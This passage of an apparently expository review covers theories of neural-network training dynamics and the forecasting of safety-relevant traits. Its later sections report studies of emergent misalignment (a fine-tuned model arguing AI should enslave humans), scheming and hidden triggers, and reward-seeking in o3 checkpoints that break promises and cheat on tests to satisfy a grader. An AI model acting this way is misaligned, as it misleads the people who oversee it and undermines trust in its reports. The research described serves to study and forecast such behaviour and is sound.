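| 900–6,500 | The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads came to attend to the previous token |
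| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first two rows agree with the early phase in Pythia. The next two conflict with Reddy's model of the induction circuit, in which the second layer's matching starts to strengthen before the first layer's attention to the previous token. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Attending to the previous token is useful in Reddy's task only as part of the circuit, but in real text it also helps to predict common sequences, so the model benefits from learning it earlier.

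The coefficient fell during the third stage. It also fell late in the training of a second transformer, which learned linear regression, as many weights in its final layers dropped to zero. In linear networks and in the usual account from singular learning theory, training moves to more complex solutions, so the coefficient should rise. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining these falls is an open problem. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), no longer has "drives" in its title and describes the evidence for a link as suggestive. The coefficient can show that something has changed, but researchers still had to use other methods to find out what.

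### The bifurcation ratio

Fuming Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a threshold for the appearance of structure from the activations alone. The method fits K Gaussian clouds to a network's activations during training without influencing the network. All clouds share a precision β, which is 1 divided by their variance. Very wide clouds fit best when all their centres lie at the average activation. Narrower clouds fit better when the centres spread out. The change happens at

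β_c = 1/λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction. If that variance is 4, then β_c is 0.25, and the centres separate once the variance of each cloud falls below 4.

Close to the threshold, the displacement ε of the centres from the average follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³

plus noise, where α is a positive constant. If β/β_c is below 1, ε shrinks to zero. If the ratio is above 1, zero is unstable and the centres move to one of two new states, ε = ±√((β − β_c)/α). On a plot against β, one stable line splits into two, and mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation. Just above the threshold, ε grows slowly from a tiny value, so visible structure can appear long after the crossing, as on the plateau of a teacher-student network.

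The headline result concerns the training of sparse autoencoders. Yang trained them for 20,000 steps on layer 6 of a finished Pythia-160M, whose weights stayed fixed. Purity measures how far a dictionary feature's activity is confined to one part of speech. A feature's purity early in training was at first unrelated to its final purity:

| Step of autoencoder training | Correlation with final purity |
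|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261, the onset of the bifurcation | 0.16 |
| 1,000, or 5% of training | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

The purest tenth of features at step 1,000 had an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth. Yang describes 0.82 as twelve times the random baseline, which is 1/15 because there are 15 parts of speech. The median active feature is a more informative baseline. It reaches 0.56, so choosing the purest features at step 1,000 raises final purity by about half. The theory predicts that the correlation is positive but doesn't predict its size. The correlation was also positive for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features and for a second type of autoencoder.

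Pythia was already fully trained when this work began, so "5% of training" does not show when it learned its features. Yang also tried fitting the clouds directly to Pythia's activations, but these vary so much more along one direction than along the others that the ratio starts above 1 and no crossing is visible. The other tests used image networks and one-layer transformers trained on modular addition.

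The modular addition runs show that an early-warning signal is not necessarily enough to predict grokking in advance. The ratio crossed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three without weight decay that never generalised in 50,000 steps. At step 100, the ratio alone therefore cannot distinguish a run that will grok from one that won't. To forecast when a run will grok, Yang adds a law fitted to finished runs, in which the delay is proportional to the weight decay to the power −1.23. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 lengthened the delay from 8,900 steps to 147,000, a factor of 16.5, whereas a delay inversely proportional to weight decay would have grown by a factor of 10.

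Engineers could use an early-warning signal to stop a failing run, but they would have to measure it during that run. In one image experiment, the ratio departed from its normal course about eight epochs before accuracy did, though there was only one run per setting and the alarm thresholds were chosen afterwards. Making a prediction in advance would require using the data and training settings to calculate how β and β_c will change. Yang proves only that they cross at some finite time if the network spreads its activations far enough.

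### Which dictionary features are reproducible?

An estimate of when a single feature emerges is only as reliable as the feature itself, and many features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

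Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so an interpretable feature is not necessarily reproducible. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem for checkpoint studies because they need large dictionaries to find rare features. Longer training increased the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, although their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions also lay in a region of activation space that was much the same for every seed, so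 the autoencoders differed mainly in how they divided that region into single features.

Dating such a region should therefore be more reliable than dating one direction in it. Averages over a whole dictionary can also be stable. Of the 21 dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia's readout, 20 gave the same window of reorganisation and the other gave the neighbouring one. The histories of individual features were much less stable. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features peaked early and then faded, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

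### Other seeds and other measures

The network's seed matters as well as the dictionary's. Ge and colleagues, Sawmya and colleagues, and He and colleagues each followed one training run per Pythia model. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they retrained their small transformer with other seeds, which suggests that large stages are repeatable. Other transitions vary much more. With a weight decay of 0.2, Yang's three modular addition runs generalised after 88,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 27,000. A theory that predicted 61,000 steps would be only one standard deviation from that average, so a single run could hardly refute it. In Reddy's task, with every label present in every context, the seed determined whether the induction head formed at all.

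The measure can also create or hide a jump. *Learning to Read Out* cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues on abilities that look sudden only because of how researchers score them. For example, accuracy can jump while the underlying probability rises smoothly. A continuous score avoids this problem, but a score computed from the model's output still depends on the readout. Flat performance can also hide changes inside the model. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often develop an interpretable partial solution while the loss is still on its plateau.

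A test of a theory should measure a quantity that corresponds to the one the theory calculates. Most of the theories calculate overlaps or mode strengths. The length of a crosscoder column or the separation between two classes along a fixed direction is closer to these quantities than benchmark accuracy is.

### Predictions nobody has calculated

Several qualitative predictions hold in transformers trained on text. The models learn common statistics before rarer and more complex ones, and their internal changes often precede changes in behaviour. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tests a more specific idea by tracking the directions a transformer uses to count characters when predicting line breaks. As these directions form, the loss briefly curves downwards in one direction, as in the single-neuron theory of grokking. Smaller starting weights delay the transition,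 as they do in linear networks.

None of these studies calculated the date of a feature before measuring it. The comparison with the theories therefore remains mostly a matter of order and direction:

| Theory | Seen across checkpoints | Not yet calculated for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks and word embeddings | Token and pair frequencies first, longer patterns later | The step at which any mode forms |
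| Reddy's induction circuit | Previous-token heads come first, contrary to the model | The time between the two heads |
| Singular learning theory | Distinct stages, but the coefficient sometimes falls | When a stage begins |
| Superposition | Total share of dimensions falls, then rises | The critical width, or which features are missing |
| Abstraction of concept directions | Not followed through pretraining | The final value for any concept |

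The first row would be the easiest to test. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could compute the strengths of its co-occurrence modes without training a network. The timing formula for word embeddings implies that modes of strength 8 and 2, both starting at 0.001, should reach half their final strength at times in the ratio 1 to 3.4. This ratio depends only weakly on the starting strength, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate as long as that rate is constant. Pythia's early checkpoints are spaced by factors of two, so the two modes would reach half strength nearly two checkpoints apart. Researchers could follow both modes as fixed combinations of words, without a sparse autoencoder. If the measured ratio differed from the prediction, the likely causes would be parts of a transformer that the theory omits, such as attention, or the rising learning rate at the start of training.

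## Traits that matter for safety

Safety researchers want to forecast traits such as dishonesty, and the internal structure that produces them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that we cannot tell from tests of today's models what the next generation will do. Its main question is therefore now whether and how future systems will come to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative.

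### Narrow training, general misconduct

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws the assistant did not mention. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small, specialised dataset. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by arguing that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

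Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in much smaller models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. In their simplest version, fine-tuning could change only one weight matrix, and only in this form:

W → W + BAᵀ

A and B are vectors. The added term measures how far the incoming activations point along A and then adds a multiple of B to the output. What the model learns from the bad advice can change this output only along B, so researchers can follow B through training as physicists follow a student's weight vector. Turner and colleagues found that B rotated sharply over a short stretch of training. Misaligned answers became more common around the same point, and the increase was most abrupt when the team multiplied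 the added term by a constant.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) looked for the transition in the model's answers instead. They compared the distributions of answers before and after each point in training to find where the answers changed fastest. Their order parameters are plain-English questions, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values, which another language model answers for each output. They then calculated how much of the total change each question captures. For example, if the two distributions differ by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of misaligned answers rises from 2% to 12%, the change in alignment is 0.1 on the same scale, or a fifth of the total. The rest could be changes in length, style or subject. Arnold and Lörch also found that the behaviour changed later than the peak in gradient size suggests.

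Both studies borrow the terms "phase transition" and "order parameter" from physics, but they measure these quantities rather than calculate them, and neither derives the step at which B turns or the number of bad examples needed. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later offered a partial explanation of why the misconduct spreads. When training penalised changes outside medicine, a model could learn to give bad advice only on medicine. However, this narrow solution needed larger weights than the general one to reach the same loss, and small random changes to the weights damaged it more. Weight decay would favour the general solution, as would the bias towards flat regions in singular learning theory. The explanation is retrospective, since the team compared the two solutions only after training had found them.

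### Forecasting a trait from the training data

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a forecast in *Persona Vectors*. They described a trait in words, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts, and prompted a model both to show it and to avoid it. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses. After they fine-tuned the model on various datasets, the average shift in activations along v correlated with the measured change in the trait (coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97).

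That shift is known only after fine-tuning. For a forecast, Chen and Arditi's team compared each response y in the training data with the response y′ that the original model gives to the same prompt:

ΔP = average of (h(y) − h(y′))·v/|v|

where h is the average activation over a response. If the training responses have an average projection of 3.1 and the model's own responses one of 1.1, ΔP is 2.0. Subtracting the model's own responses matters because some prompts produce high projections whatever the training data contain. Datasets with a larger ΔP produced larger changes in the trait, including some datasets that contained only mistakes in mathematics or medicine.

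This method needs the starting model and the data, but no training run on that data. However, turning a ΔP of 2.0 into an expected trait score requires fitting a line to models already fine-tuned on other datasets. The result is a fitted prediction of how strong the trait will be at the end of fine-tuning, and it does not give the step at which the trait appears.

The chain rule suggests why the method works. If z is a trait score that depends smoothly on the weights, a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes it by about

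Δz = −η ∇z·∇L

where ∇z and ∇L are the slopes of the trait and the loss with respect to the weights. The trait grows if the step that makes the training responses more likely also raises the trait. ΔP is a cheap substitute for this product, computed from activations. The formula covers only one step, and both slopes change during training, so it doesn't yield the fitted line. Researchers also have to name the trait beforehand. A dataset that produces some unexpected kind of misconduct could have a low ΔP on every vector they thought to check.

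### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of imitating a fixed set of answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model might learn the task as its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

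Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implies the reverse. They then give both copies the same task and measure reward-seeking by the difference in behaviour. Putting these claims in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

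The team applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise in order to finish:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than either rate alone. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because both mention honesty so often. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the models had not simply become more responsive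 to documents in general.

In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader works in many environments, but they give no equation for that growth. The method measures only behaviour, so it can't identify the direction or circuit that represents the grader.

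*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, including their training environments, so this result doesn't refute the o3 measurements. But it shows that "more reinforcement learning produces more reward-seeking" is too simple a forecast. A theory has to specify which properties of the model and its training matter.

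### Equations for the spread of a trait

Evolutionary biologists have an equation for a similar problem. Let z be 1 for attempts that show a trait and 0 for the others, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies an attempt's probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The Price equation, in its simplest form, is then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/(average of w)

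Suppose 20% of a model's attempts mention the grader, and these have w = 0.6 while the others have w = 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average of w is 0.52, so the share rises by 0.016 / 0.52 ≈ 3.1 percentage points, to 23.1%. If no attempt mentions the grader, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread, however useful it would be.

A trait can change during training without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a model consisting of a table of probabilities for a finite set of actions. The reward depended on each action's quality and not on a separate trait that was correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and curves reconstructed with the Price equation overlapped the observed ones. The paper also applies the equation to reinforcement learning in small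 language models, with traits defined from their outputs and activations. *Price’s equation for neural networks*, an earlier forum post, draws the same analogy for ordinary gradient descent.

These equations give the next small change from the current covariance, but that covariance changes as the model learns. In the example, attempts that ignore the grader might improve until they earn just as much as the others, and the trait would then stop spreading. Forecasting a whole run therefore requires calculating how the covariance will change, as Saad and Solla did for the overlaps of student and teacher.

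Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most earlier arguments about these pressures were verbal. The framework predicts that more varied training, with total compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports that the framework holds across several reinforcement learning pipelines. These tests support the decomposition, but forecasting the outcome of a new run would also require predicting the size of each pressure beforehand.

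### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, gives a possible mechanism for the effect of variety. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, r the average reward of such attempts, and l the average reward of the others, which rely on skills specific to one environment. The expected reward is

J = pr + (1 − p)l

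If training moves the log-odds of p along the slope of J, at a rate α, then

dp/dt = αp²(1 − p)²(r − l)

Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than the local skills do. But when p is small, it grows in proportion to p², which is very slow. The overlap of a student unit grows the same way when the information exponent is 3. Meanwhile the local skills improve, so the advantage r − l may disappear before p has grown much.

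Additional environments change this race if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills do not. In the extreme case of perfect transfer between n environments, p grows n times as fast while each local skill learns at its old speed. Let G be the total of α(r − l), added up over the time before the local skill catches up. While p is small, the equation has a simple solution, and reward-seeking takes off if

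n > 1/(G p_0)

where p_0 is the starting probability. With G = 2, a model that reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts needs more than 50 environments, and one that does so in 0.1% needs more than 500. Holding total compute fixed leads to the same condition, provided the run is long enough. Each environment then receives a smaller share of the training, so its local skill improves n times more slowly, while p grows at the speed it would have in a single environment.

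The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same pattern. The critical number of environments rises as the starting probability falls, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The pattern held qualitatively when environments differed and transfer depended on their similarity. However, in some of these simulations the post adjusted a scale to put the critical numbers in a convenient range, so only the slopes are informative there.

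The post says it is unrealistic to assume that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that one number per environment describes the tendency, and that local skills do not help a reward-seeking attempt. Readers also pointed out that generality does not distinguish reward-seeking from useful abilities, since arithmetic also transfers well. Like the post, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues, informally, that training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances. These arguments explain why general strategies spread, but which one becomes dominant depends on their starting probabilities, how much reward they earn and how fast they improve.

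The starting probability comes from the earlier stages of training, so two models could respond differently to the same reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this dependence as "rich-get-richer". Different starting probabilities may partly explain the different results on o3 and Olmo, but nobody has measured p_0, G and transfer in both. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models in which researchers can set or measure such quantities. If the equations fit there, the next step would be to measure the same quantities in large runs.

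### Choosing data to produce a structure

Singular learning theory offers a different way to connect training data to traits. In *You Are What You Eat*, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment methods work by choosing what data a model trains on, so the success of these methods depends on how data shape the model's internal structure and how that structure behaves in new situations.

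The free energy NL + λ log N shows one way this could go wrong. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a shortcut's, because the shortcut fails in rare cases, but a λ that is 10 higher. The posterior then favours the shortcut until N reaches about 117,000 examples. A developer who checks only common cases would see the two solutions perform equally well.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies such shortcuts in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese when it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret (the reward lost compared with the best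 policy) fell and the estimated λ rose. The middle policy is a safety concern because the agent has learned to reach a place instead of the goal, yet still succeeds in many episodes. The theory predicts the movement from simple to complex policies, but not whether training will stop at the middle one.

George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) try to turn the theory into a method for control, which they call patterning. They ask which change in the data would produce a wanted internal structure. They use susceptibilities, which measure how much a quantity inside the network responds when one kind of data becomes slightly more common. For small changes, the responses add up:

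Δμ = χ Δh

where Δh lists the changes in the data mixture, Δμ the changes in the internal quantities, and the matrix χ contains the susceptibilities. In an invented example, increasing data type 1 by one unit raises circuit 1 by 2 and circuit 2 by 1, and increasing data type 2 raises both circuits by 1. To strengthen circuit 1 by 0.1 and leave circuit 2 alone, the developer should increase type 1 by 0.1 and reduce type 2 by 0.1.

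Wang and Murfet used this approach to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a balanced-brackets task, they also influenced which of several algorithms a network learned, even though all of them fit the training data perfectly. Because these interventions had predicted effects, they are stronger evidence than a correlation found in saved checkpoints. But researchers must estimate χ from trained networks, and the linear formula holds only for small changes. Close to a sharp transition, where a forecast would be most useful, a small change in the data can have a large effect and the formula may fail.

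### Averages and guarantees

Simon and colleagues want to combine such results into a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that predicts coarse quantities from first principles. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They argue that the theory would be useful for safety because governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI and will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the variables that matter for oversight and give interpretability researchers a firmer basis for deciding what to look for.

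This programme emphasises accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, which is a limitation for many safety questions. A model that behaves badly on one input in a million can still match a theory of its average behaviour almost perfectly.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes to work towards guarantees using renormalisation, which physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. Each step averages over the finest details and rescales what remains. Quantities that grow from one step to the next are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. If a detail's effect halves at every step, it is about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, and a theory of the coarser level can leave that detail out with a known error.

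Nobody yet knows what the steps should be for a neural network. Candidates for the scale include the length of text, the noise level in an image generator and the ranking of modes by strength. Researchers already set a crude scale when they choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, which splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues want the scale of the analysis to match one that the network itself uses, with bounds, or at least warning signs, to show when finer details are safe to ignore. They don't claim that neural networks can be renormalised in the strict sense used in physics.

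The proposal is a research agenda and does not yet offer a guarantee for a working model. Hidden triggers show why such a guarantee would be hard to provide. A phrase that makes a model misbehave may almost never occur and may account for only a tiny part of the model's activations, so a method that ranks details by their average size would discard it. The method would have to rank details by how much they can affect behaviour.

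### Objections to the programme

Many concepts that matter for safety have no mathematical definition. Unlike a teacher's weight vector, which is a list of numbers, honesty depends on context and on what the speaker believes. Simon and colleagues accept that no theory will describe everything and aim for one that leaves out detail to gain insight. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests changing the concepts instead, because words such as "honest" may suit language models poorly and a vocabulary based on how training works could support better science. One candidate is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through training.

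The reward-seeking test shows that researchers can make a useful measurement with two sets of documents and a behaviour they can count, even without a definition of honesty that everyone accepts. This only partly answers the objection, because a theory still has to connect the counted behaviour to the training data. Someone could also correctly calculate the spread of a well-defined pattern and learn little about the harm people care about.

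Theory also lags behind practice. Most exact results concern networks with one or two layers, while companies release new models every few months. Simon and colleagues reply that theory already has practical uses. Developers use scaling laws to divide their computing budget, and methods for transferring training settings from small models to large ones reduce trial and error. These examples give some reason to expect that regularities in small models will carry over to large ones, but they concern performance and stability, and don't establish that any particular trait will carry over.

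The third difficulty is characterizing the training data. Researchers can inspect every example, yet Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions have "defied simple characterization". Word embeddings are a partial exception, since theorists predicted their directions from counts of word pairs. Theorists have no comparable statistic for the data properties behind sycophancy or deception. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the data are the model's own attempts. Researchers know the environments and the grader before the run, but they can't see the attempts in advance, and the distribution of attempts shifts with every update.

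### What an advance prediction would need

A forecast needs a measurable definition of the trait, fixed in advance. For reward-seeking, it could be the gap in behaviour between the two sets of documents on a fixed list of tasks. To count as a feature of the network and not just of its behaviour, the trait would also need a direction or circuit whose removal closes the gap.

The calculation must use statistics that are available before the run. For fine-tuning, these could be projections of the training responses, as in the persona-vector method. For reinforcement learning, they would include how often the starting model reasons about its grader, how much reward it earns by doing so, and how well the habit transfers between environments. Developers could measure all three on the starting model and in short trial runs. The forecast would still be close to an advance prediction if the trial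 runs supply only these inputs and no constant is fitted to the spread of the trait itself.

The theory has to predict a threshold, such as a number of training environments or a share of bad examples, with a range of uncertainty. Predicting only that the trait will increase is too weak to guide a decision. If the threshold lies between 200 and 400 environments, a developer can train on fewer than 200 to stay below it, or train on 500 and check whether the trait appears.

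| | Induction head | Persona-vector forecast | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Prefix-matching score | Trait score from a judge | Gap between two sets of beliefs |
| Known beforehand | Batch size and context size | Projections of the training responses | Environments and grader, but not p_0, G or transfer |
| Threshold | Fitted number of updates | None, the trait is predicted on a continuous scale | Number of environments, in a toy model |
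| Evidence on errors | Cross-validation | Correlation across datasets | None for a forecast |

Finally, a forecast needs an error rate, measured on runs that were not used to develop the method. When a trait is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs develop the trait, and that a method detects 8 of them but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the other 90. It raises 17 alarms, of which 9 are false. The miss rate is harder to estimate. Even if a method caught the trait in all of 30 runs that developed it, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

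No company trains 30 frontier models under comparable conditions, and the same settings with a different random seed can produce different results. Error rates will therefore have to come from many small models, followed by a few published forecasts for large ones. Such forecasts could use the measurement from the o3 study, and experiments could test the threshold from the toy model of reinforcement learning. A first experiment could publish the number of environments at which the gap should open, then train small language models on 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 environments with the same total compute.
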